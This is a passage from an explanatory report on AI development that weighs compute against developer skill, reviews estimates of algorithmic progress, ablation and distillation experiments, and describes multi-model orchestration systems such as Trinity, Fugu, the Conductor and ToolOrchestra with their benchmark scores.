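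Growth in compute over time is also different from the gap between rivals. R1 and o1 were perhaps tenfold apart in compute, so a company competing with OpenAI in 2025 didn't have to make up a 5,000-fold difference. A 41-fold or 61-fold difference in efficiency is much larger than that tenfold gap. Compute could therefore explain most of the progress since 2022 while skill determines which of several well-funded companies is ahead. The main reason to doubt this is that the most efficient developers in the study tend to make small models, and their advantage may not carry over to large ones.

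### Evidence from later models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the study on newer models. They gathered scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, including releases up to March 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

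Between 2024 and early 2025, a boundary fitted to one group of open-weight models still held well for models from the following months on MMLU-Pro and three other tests. The share of later models that beat the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so the same compute produced better results over time.

This supports part of what Mertens and colleagues found. In their regression, δ is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so shared progress on MMLU-Pro stopped after mid-2024. Two different methods therefore give the same result, that a given amount of compute produced about the same score on this test for a while.

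But they may agree because of the test. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds little, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Measuring performance with MMLU-Pro therefore misses much of what developers achieve through post-training and tends to make compute look more important. When Mertens and colleagues used MATH instead, shared progress had the same effect as 11 times the compute, and the spread between individual models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Compute still accounted for 73–75% of the top model's score.

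Zhang and colleagues don't estimate separate effects for developers, so they can't confirm or refute that some developers have a "secret sauce". They find that base models trained with more compute often score lower than those trained with less, which is hard to explain if only compute matters. After post-training, the best scores at each level of compute rise much more steadily as compute increases.

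### How fast methods improve

Published estimates of how quickly compute efficiency improves differ so much that they can support almost any view of a follower's prospects.

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The paper studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023. A year later, Ho and colleagues used their combined scale to estimate a rate of about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold. The shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' regression works out to a little over threefold a year, since the midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart.

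Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and benefits from every improvement. The table shows how long the follower would take to match a capability the leader has today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The leader will have moved on by then, so even the fastest rate doesn't put the follower at the frontier.

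The sixfold estimate comes from the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the amount of capability that compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. With k = 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Everything depends on k, and they could estimate it from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first two generations give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, and the third gives 20-fold. If compute buys less capability, better methods must have done more of the work, and the estimate rises. With the uncertainty within each generation, the range is from 1-fold, or no progress at all, to 50-fold.

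MIRI used a more direct method. It took a fixed score on an index of ten tests, found each model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. Across different scores, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. The weights were subjective, and the individual results ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold.

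Results that extreme can arise when two models come out close together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold gain each month would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. But the difference between the two models reflects one company being more efficient than the other.

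Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised a similar objection to MIRI's estimate. He suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are widely considered wasteful with compute, caused the high rates. MIRI's full analysis includes a rerun without them, in which the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong, but he still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. His own forecast for one capability level over the following year implied a roughly 13-fold fall, so the two sides disagreed much less about catching up than the published range suggests.

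The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. MIRI estimates how little compute somebody needs to repeat what a leader has done, and it counts help from the leader's own models. Ho and colleagues estimate how much methods have improved at the frontier, so they leave out distilled models. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training and mostly concerns years before the recent improvements in post-training. The choice of tests also affects the estimates, since MIRI's index gives weight to newer skills such as using tools, which few developers trained for in 2023.

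There may be no single rate of efficiency gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that gains can depend on the size of the training run and on the older method used for comparison. In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. The higher estimates are more relevant to followers, because they can distil, and the lower ones to how fast a leader could advance without more chips.

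### Compute and skill grow together

All of these estimates depend on separating the effect of compute from the effect of skill, but companies with more of one tend to have more of the other. A company that raises billions of dollars buys chips and also hires the most sought-after researchers. Suppose it has ten times a rival's compute, and its better methods are worth another tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold advantage adds 0.4 to the log-odds, its model leads by 0.8. An analyst who sees only the compute will attribute the full 0.8 to it, which is twice its real effect.

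The developer term in Mertens and colleagues' regression removes some of this error by comparing each company's large models with its small ones, so any skill that went equally into both cancels out. But the regression assigns each company a single value of ν for the whole period. If OpenAI's staff and methods improved as its compute grew, and other companies didn't improve at the same pace, the regression may attribute the improvement to compute. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to test for this.

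These comparisons can also make compute look less useful than it is, if more skilled developers use less of it. A developer with excellent methods may choose to use less compute, and one that is short of chips has a strong reason to become efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this may have happened in the study behind the threefold estimate. The estimated exponent for the benefit of more training data was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in that study, which compared existing models.

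Because the estimated effect of data is so small, the study attributes most of the improvement to better methods. Whitfill's first guess is that the study could overstate the growth rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, which, taken literally, would reduce a threefold gain each year to about 13%. He warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, but his simulations show how sensitive the estimate is. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a moderate link between good methods and large datasets produced an estimate of 16.5%, and an equally strong link in the opposite direction produced one of 93%.

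Compute and skill are even harder to separate because people and ideas move between companies. Researchers leave companies with many chips for companies with few, as Epoch AI points out, and they bring what they learned from expensive experiments. In a regression, their new employer looks skilful, although part of that skill came from experiments run on another company's compute. An idea that every company picks up looks like shared progress.

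Adding more models of the same kind won't solve this, because the companies that build them will also have chosen how much compute to use. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill suggests running randomized experiments or finding an event that changed how much compute developers had without changing how good their methods were. The American export controls on chips come fairly close, but they also gave Chinese developers a reason to improve their methods.

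## Experiments on training methods and distillation

Researchers can separate the effects of compute and skill by training models themselves. They hold compute fixed, change one part of the method and measure the effect. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies can afford to do this at frontier scale, so most published experiments use very small models, and applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

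### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, a researcher replaces one innovation in a modern training recipe with its predecessor and retrains the model. The gain from the innovation is the extra compute that the older version needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to find the sources of the past decade's progress. Ho and colleagues had estimated that compute efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

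| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions, replacing sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer mathematical function inside the network, replacing GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalize, replacing layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training step | under 1.05-fold |

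These gains multiply to about 3.4-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the changes at once, the model became only 1.33 times less efficient. They attribute the difference to the parts of a training recipe working best together. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a complete Model T, so testing the engine alone would exaggerate how much engines have improved. They also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than papers that test it later.

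They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network design that reads text one token at a time, and found a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better datasets, the total was about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. On their fitted curves, ten times the compute reduces a modern transformer's loss above the floor by about 19%, and an LSTM's by about 14%. The transformer's advantage, measured in compute saved, therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as a 2023 budget, the curves imply a 352-fold gain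 in compute efficiency from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

The other large gain came from rebalancing model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla to show that data should grow about as fast as the model. Under their fitted curves, the same developer would make the model 2.8 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from those curves without training new models. By their formula, the benefit is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7-fold at the 2023 compute budget.

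Everything else contributed about 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

The total is very uncertain because the estimate extends the curves about 100,000-fold beyond the largest experiments, which used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better if people had spent as many years tuning them as transformers. The share due to the two large changes is less uncertain, because they account for most of the progress across all these variations.

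That share may even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

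A steeper curve makes a lead in compute more valuable. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's compute. The leader's model has about 14% less loss above the floor than the rival's if both train LSTMs, and 19% less if both train transformers. Switching to transformers helps both companies, but it helps the leader more. The effect is modest for companies tenfold apart and very large for anyone working at a much smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods cut the compute needed perhaps 20-fold over the decade, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

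Compute can also help a developer recognise a good idea. A team that tested the Chinchilla rule at 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen almost no benefit and might have dropped it. Forethought argues that large experiments partly replace good research judgement, because even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. This is plausible, but some good ideas can be recognised without large experiments, since the transformer already had a clear advantage in very small runs.

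### Data against model design

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may matter more than the network's design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

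Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But they put the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, the combined improvement is much smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

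The result seems to favour skilled developers with few chips, since choosing and filtering data depends on people and judgement, but it may not hold at the frontier. A large model can absorb far more poor text than a small one, which has little spare capacity, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also point out that many design advances were valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing, a benefit that experiments with small models will miss.

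### How much compute an innovation takes

If most innovations required huge experiments, a developer with few chips could only copy them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded how fast the hardware could run, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second).

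| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Relates all parts of a text to each other | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

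Barnett then asked which innovations would have been impossible under a cap on compute. A cap of eight H100s, or about 8,000 TFLOP/s, would have ruled out ZeRO but none of the others in the table. A cap on total FLOP would have allowed ZeRO, because its inventors needed many chips but only for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, often because they did the same calculation more efficiently, which could be checked without training a whole model. Across the full catalogue, a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half the innovations, as would a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

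The transformer is the clearest example of how an innovation can take little compute to find and still help the companies with the most chips the most. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, but the benefit of their idea grew with the compute of whoever adopted it.

The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies keep secret, so finding these methods took more compute than it shows. But researchers under a cap would get by with fewer chips, for instance by running them for longer. The compute used for a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, which would still be a tenth to a hundredth of the hardware companies used to train frontier models in 2025. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips would therefore have enough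 to invent methods like these. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations catalogued for its V3 model, though companies tend to cite their own work, which may inflate that share.

### How distillation works

A developer can also skip some of the research by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a finished one. In the original form, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% chance and "Lyon" 4%, the student learns both numbers. Companies that sell access to their models don't usually reveal enough of these probabilities, so customers who distil from them train only on the text the models produce.

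The developer first collects questions or tasks and has the teacher model answer them, ideally with its reasoning written out. Staff or software then discard the wrong and badly written answers. The student model trains on the rest by predicting each token, as in pre-training. After that, the developer often applies reinforcement learning.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) splits the compute for distillation into running the teacher and training the student. For example, DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each of those parameters, and training on it takes about 6 FLOP per student parameter. For a student with 7 billion parameters, one pass through the data would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the teacher and 1.7 × 10²⁰ for the student.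 The total is less than one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train R1.

That comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. A customer who distils from a commercial model also uses the seller's compute to run the teacher. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for this reason. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models.

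The R1 results from early 2025 show how much of a teacher model's ability a distilled student can keep. The benchmarks are AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
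| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches R1 on MATH but is far behind on AIME. Distillation therefore appears to save much more compute when judged by MATH than by AIME. Epoch AI found savings of more than a hundredfold in pre-training compute on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA.

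### When distillation beats reinforcement learning

More recent experiments are less encouraging for a developer that wants to learn from somebody else's model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with reinforcement learning at equal training compute. In this version of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Reinforcement learning gives the student only one score per answer, so the student should learn more from each attempt with distillation. But the teacher also has to process every token. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes nearly five times as much compute as in reinforcement learning.

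Reinforcement learning generally outperformed distillation. In programming, a student with 4 billion parameters reached 46.4% after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7%, after 68.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even without the teacher's computation, distillation used about 26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than 40 times as much as reinforcement learning. Students also tended to write longer and longer answers, which wasted compute.

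Liu and colleagues then tested the case that should favour distillation most, using mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved. Reinforcement learning again gave better results on problems of the same kind. An outside teacher gave better results only when the student made one attempt per problem instead of the standard eight, and that advantage disappeared in programming.

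A teacher trained from the student itself did much better. Liu and colleagues trained a copy of the student with reinforcement learning and distilled it back into the original. The original reached the copy's accuracy in mathematics with a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. This saves no compute in a single subject, since the developer has to train the copy first. But training separate models for mathematics and programming and distilling both into one took 42% less compute in total than training one model on both subjects. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent models from Chinese developers, use the same general approach.

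These experiments used student models of at most 8 billion parameters and subjects where a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. They also didn't test the common practice of training on a teacher's finished text. Still, they give reason to doubt that a stronger teacher automatically produces a better student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites other work in which larger or better-trained teachers stopped helping or made the student worse. And if distillation works best between closely related models, a company with many chips can use it on its own models at least as well as a follower can use it on a rival's.

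### Can a follower make up a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI doubts that original ideas, copying and distillation can together make up for a tenfold gap in compute, mainly because the leaders also benefit from original ideas and copying.

It accepts that scarce compute can encourage labs to try bold, original ideas, since a failed gamble costs less when the training run is small. DeepSeek has come up with several influential methods. But the leading labs can pay researchers far more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also produced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Many of the published methods in Barnett's catalogue needed little compute, which weakens Epoch AI's point that testing new ideas takes a lot of it. But the catalogue doesn't show that followers find good methods faster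 than leaders do.

Copying takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. The delay may sometimes be very short, at least for a company with plenty of compute, since Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks. A copy can also perform worse than the original. The academic team that imitated AlphaFold 2 used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for the original.

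Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the training compute followers need severalfold, but the evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its recipe. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version only 56% of the time, though the smaller version probably has several times fewer parameters. Reductions in parameters and data don't directly show how much training compute was saved. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Frontier companies could also stop selling access to their best models.

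If distillation provides a threefold gain, it shrinks a tenfold gap to about 3.3-fold. Most followers could fail to close the remaining gap, but one exceptional company could still manage it, since Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in efficiency between developers, though mostly among small models.

Open models also seem to have caught up faster than Epoch AI's argument might suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that in each generation of AI, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. In its account, however, a frontier company still starts each generation, and the others then work out what it did. Interconnects cautions that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, approach tests in a way that makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

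People disagree about how much of this catching up depends on distillation. Millidge (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a useful start before reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. He says followers could pay human experts to write the same kind of data, but they distil because it is cheaper. DeepSeek also trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning and no distilled examples, although the result was less polished.

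If Millidge is right, the route Epoch AI considers most promising is worth less than Epoch thinks. But more of the followers' progress would then come from their own ability to develop models, which strengthens the case that talent is a limit. Cutting off their access to frontier models would help to settle the question. If their lag grew soon afterwards, distillation had probably accounted for much of their progress.

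## How several models are built into one system

The builder of a multi-model system pays to use a strong model for each request, rather than training another model to imitate it, as in distillation. The builder only has to train the part that decides which models to call and what to ask them.

### Four designs

Suppose a customer asks an AI product to fix a software bug. In the simplest design, a single model works on the bug inside a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, until the program runs correctly. Sakana AI says such harnesses often improve results substantially, so a fair comparison between a multi-model system and a single model requires a good harness for the single model too.

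A router sends each request to the model that seems most likely to succeed. Only one model processes the request, so routing costs little more than calling that model directly.

In a fixed panel, several models answer the same request, and the same one always merges the answers. The published method Mixture-of-Agents and OpenRouter's product Fusion both work this way. Sakana AI argues that such panels struggle to beat the merging model alone on subjects outside that model's expertise.

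A trained orchestrator writes a new plan for each request. If the request is to fix a bug, it might have one model find the cause, a second write the fix and a third check it.

A router can only return an answer that one of its models would have given, so its score can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, a perfect router would score 84% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 60% if they fail on the same questions. Panels and orchestrators can exceed this limit because one model can correct another's partly right answer, but they can also do worse because a bad check can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

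### Choosing a model: Trinity and Fugu

Fugu's basic version builds on a research system called Trinity. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model of only 0.6 billion parameters coordinates seven worker models. The small model never answers the request itself. As it processes the text, it produces a hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the request. A selection head, a single layer with about 10,000 parameters, turns those numbers into a score for each worker and chooses whether the selected worker should plan, do the work or check it. The system goes through these steps up to five times and stops early if a checker accepts the answer.

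To build Trinity, Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters using evolutionary search. The algorithm makes about 32 slightly altered copies of the current parameters, tests each one 16 times, and averages the best copies to get the next version. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, this method scored 61.5%, compared with 25.3% for a basic form of reinforcement learning on a similar budget. With no limit on the length of the workers' answers, Trinity scored 86.2%, and GPT-5, its best worker, scored 83.8%.

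A strong model can't necessarily coordinate other models well without being trained to. When Xu and colleagues only instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to coordinate the models in Trinity's place, the system averaged 53.8% across four tests, compared with 70.4% for Trinity. Sending every step to Gemini itself would have scored higher, at 63.0%.

However, those four tests favour coordination, because Xu and colleagues chose the tests and the workers together to find the combination where using the best model for each test would reduce errors the most. The gains were smaller on other tests. On the AIME mathematics competition, Trinity scored 50.0% and the best single models 46.7%, a difference of one question out of 30. On BigCodeBench, another programming test, Trinity only tied with Claude Sonnet 4.

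Fugu keeps the selection head but drops the roles, so it only chooses which worker gets the request. It does this without writing any text, which saves time. Sakana AI trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the company ran every worker several times on each training question. If r̄ᵢⱼ is the average success of worker j on question i, that worker's target share is

pᵢ(j) = exp(r̄ᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ᵢₖ / τ)

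This formula, called a softmax, turns the workers' scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly the shares favour the best worker. Suppose three workers succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. If τ is 0.1, their target shares are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. If τ is 1, the shares are 41%, 37% and 22%.

Training then adjusts the head, along with some scaling factors in the language model beneath it, to reduce the average over all questions of

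KL(p ‖ π) = Σⱼ p(j) × ln(p(j) / π(j))

Here π(j) is the share that the head currently gives to worker j. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the head's shares match the targets. With τ at 0.1, the loss is 0.50 for a head that gives the three workers equal shares, and 0.66 for one that gives 98% to the best worker and 1% to each of the others. The overconfident head does worse because the second worker was nearly as good as the first, information that would be lost by training only on the name of the best worker.

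In the second stage, Sakana AI used evolutionary search on complete tasks from Claude Code, Codex and similar harnesses, because success on single questions doesn't show how well a model edits files or recovers from errors during a long job. Each run scored 1 if Fugu completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Measuring every possible choice in advance, as in the first stage, would have required far too many model queries. Xu and colleagues had estimated about 87 billion for tasks with five turns, compared with 147,000 for a single choice of worker.

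Fugu chooses a model at every turn, so it can switch models partway through a job. On Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, often switching to Opus for difficult debugging.

### Writing a plan: the Conductor and Fugu-Ultra

Fugu-Ultra, the stronger and slower version, builds on another research system, the Conductor. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained this 7-billion-parameter model to write plans in ordinary language. Each plan has up to five steps, and each step specifies a worker model, its instructions and which earlier answers it can see. For a programming problem, the Conductor might assign one model to devise an algorithm and another to read that algorithm and write the code.

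Nielsen and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, using 960 problems and two H100 chips. A plan earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to a right answer. In each of 200 rounds, the model wrote 64 plans for each of four problems, or 51,200 plans in total. The finished system costs about 2.4 cents per question, and at that price the workers' answers during training would have cost roughly $1,200. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

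The Conductor helped most when its workers could do little reasoning. With each worker limited to 4,096 tokens and minimal reasoning, it scored 66.7% on AIME, 20 points above the best worker. Without those limits, it scored 93.3% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%. On LiveCodeBench, removing the limits shrank its lead from 6.8 points to 1.0. Much of the benefit in the restricted tests probably came from extra thinking, which a good reasoning model can do by itself.

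A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose the same workers as the larger one but scored lower, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to the larger model's better instructions. They also trained a Conductor to work with whichever models were available. Using only open-weight models, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, although Sonnet ran with reasoning turned off.

Nielsen and colleagues say that all but one of the rival multi-model methods cost more to run than the Conductor. By their own figures, MasRouter is a second exception, at 1.3 cents per question. But its average score was 15 points lower than the Conductor's, so the Conductor may still be worth the extra money.

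For Fugu-Ultra, Sakana AI scaled up the Conductor's training and added long jobs in which the workers use tools. Workers that could see everything the others had done tended to follow the first one's approach and add little. Fugu-Ultra therefore hides each worker's actions from the others while a plan is running, except for answers the plan allows them to see. Workers on later plans can see the whole record, so they don't have to find the same files again.

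In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 built a server for software packages and confirmed it was working. Opus 4.8 then checked the job and found that the confirmation had come from a leftover server process. GPT-5.5 used this and other criticisms to finish the job. Sakana AI chose the example, so it isn't evidence of how often such checks succeed, but it shows how a second model can add something that a router can't.

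### Fugu's launch scores

These are some of the scores Sakana AI published at launch, in percent. In most cases, the company measured only Fugu's scores, as it did in its comparison with Fable 5.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
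| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions in many subjects) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 94.8 | 84.9 |

Fugu-Ultra beat all three of these workers on seven of the 11 tests in the technical report, tied for the best score on one and lost to at least one worker on three. Some of the wins were tiny, such as its lead of about five questions out of 2,500 on Humanity's Last Exam.

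Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is weak evidence that it is better at programming, because OpenAI later judged about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks to be broken. The basic Fugu scored 10 points less than Opus 4.8 on the same test, even though Sakana AI's router could have chosen Opus 4.8 every time.

Sakana AI also ran experiments in which every system had the same settings. In one, each system spent about 14 hours improving the training code for a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had an average prediction error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Both results varied between runs by more than that difference, so the experiment doesn't support the company's claim that Fugu-Ultra outperformed every individual model.

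The result was clearer on a task with little existing training data. The systems had to write a program that works out the reading order of characters scattered across old Japanese letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776, the best single model's scored 0.642, and the basic Fugu's scored 0.473. The test used only 25 pages, and the systems improved their programs using scores on expert-annotated pages, so it doesn't show how well the programs would work on new letters.

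### Saving money: ToolOrchestra and HydraFusion

A multi-model system can also be useful if it matches the best model for less money. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) included cost in the training of its orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong. The orchestrator works for up to 50 turns, and at each turn it can search the web, run code or call another model, from small mathematics specialists to GPT-5.

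A successful attempt earns a reward based on its correctness, cost, speed and use of the tools the user prefers, each weighted by the user's preferences. Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. If the cheapest and the most expensive attempts in a batch both succeed while others fail, the cheapest earns 1.5 and the most expensive earns 1. A failed attempt earns nothing, however cheap it was, so the model can't learn to save money by giving up.

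Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator on thousands of tasks that other language models had generated, and they varied the available tools and prices so that it wouldn't simply learn to prefer one tool. The training corrected a tendency to rely too much on one model. Without it, GPT-5 passed most of its work to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, and a small open model relied heavily on GPT-5.

The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with GPT-5's 35.1%, and Su and colleagues report that it was 2.5 times as efficient. On τ²-Bench, a test of using software tools for customers, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and beat a system that used GPT-5 for every step, at about 30% of GPT-5's cost. These results are stronger evidence that an orchestrator saves money than that it advances the frontier, since its lead on Humanity's Last Exam is only two points.

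HydraFusion, which GitHub released as a research preview in September 2026, falls between a router and an orchestrator. It chooses one of three fixed patterns for each coding request. In the first, one model does the whole job. In the second, a cheap model writes a draft, which goes to a stronger model only if it fails a check. In the third, one model writes a draft, a model from a different family criticises it, and the first model revises it once.

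The arithmetic of the second pattern is simple. If a draft costs c, the strong model costs C, and the check accepts a share a of the drafts, then ignoring the cost of the check,

average cost = c + (1 − a) × C

If a draft costs a fifth as much as the strong model's answer and the check accepts 70% of drafts, the average cost is half that of always using the strong model. If the check accepts only 10%, the average cost is 10% higher than using the strong model alone. Quality also depends on the check, because every bad draft it accepts reaches the customer.

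GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* compares the system with Anthropic's Opus 5 on three coding tests.

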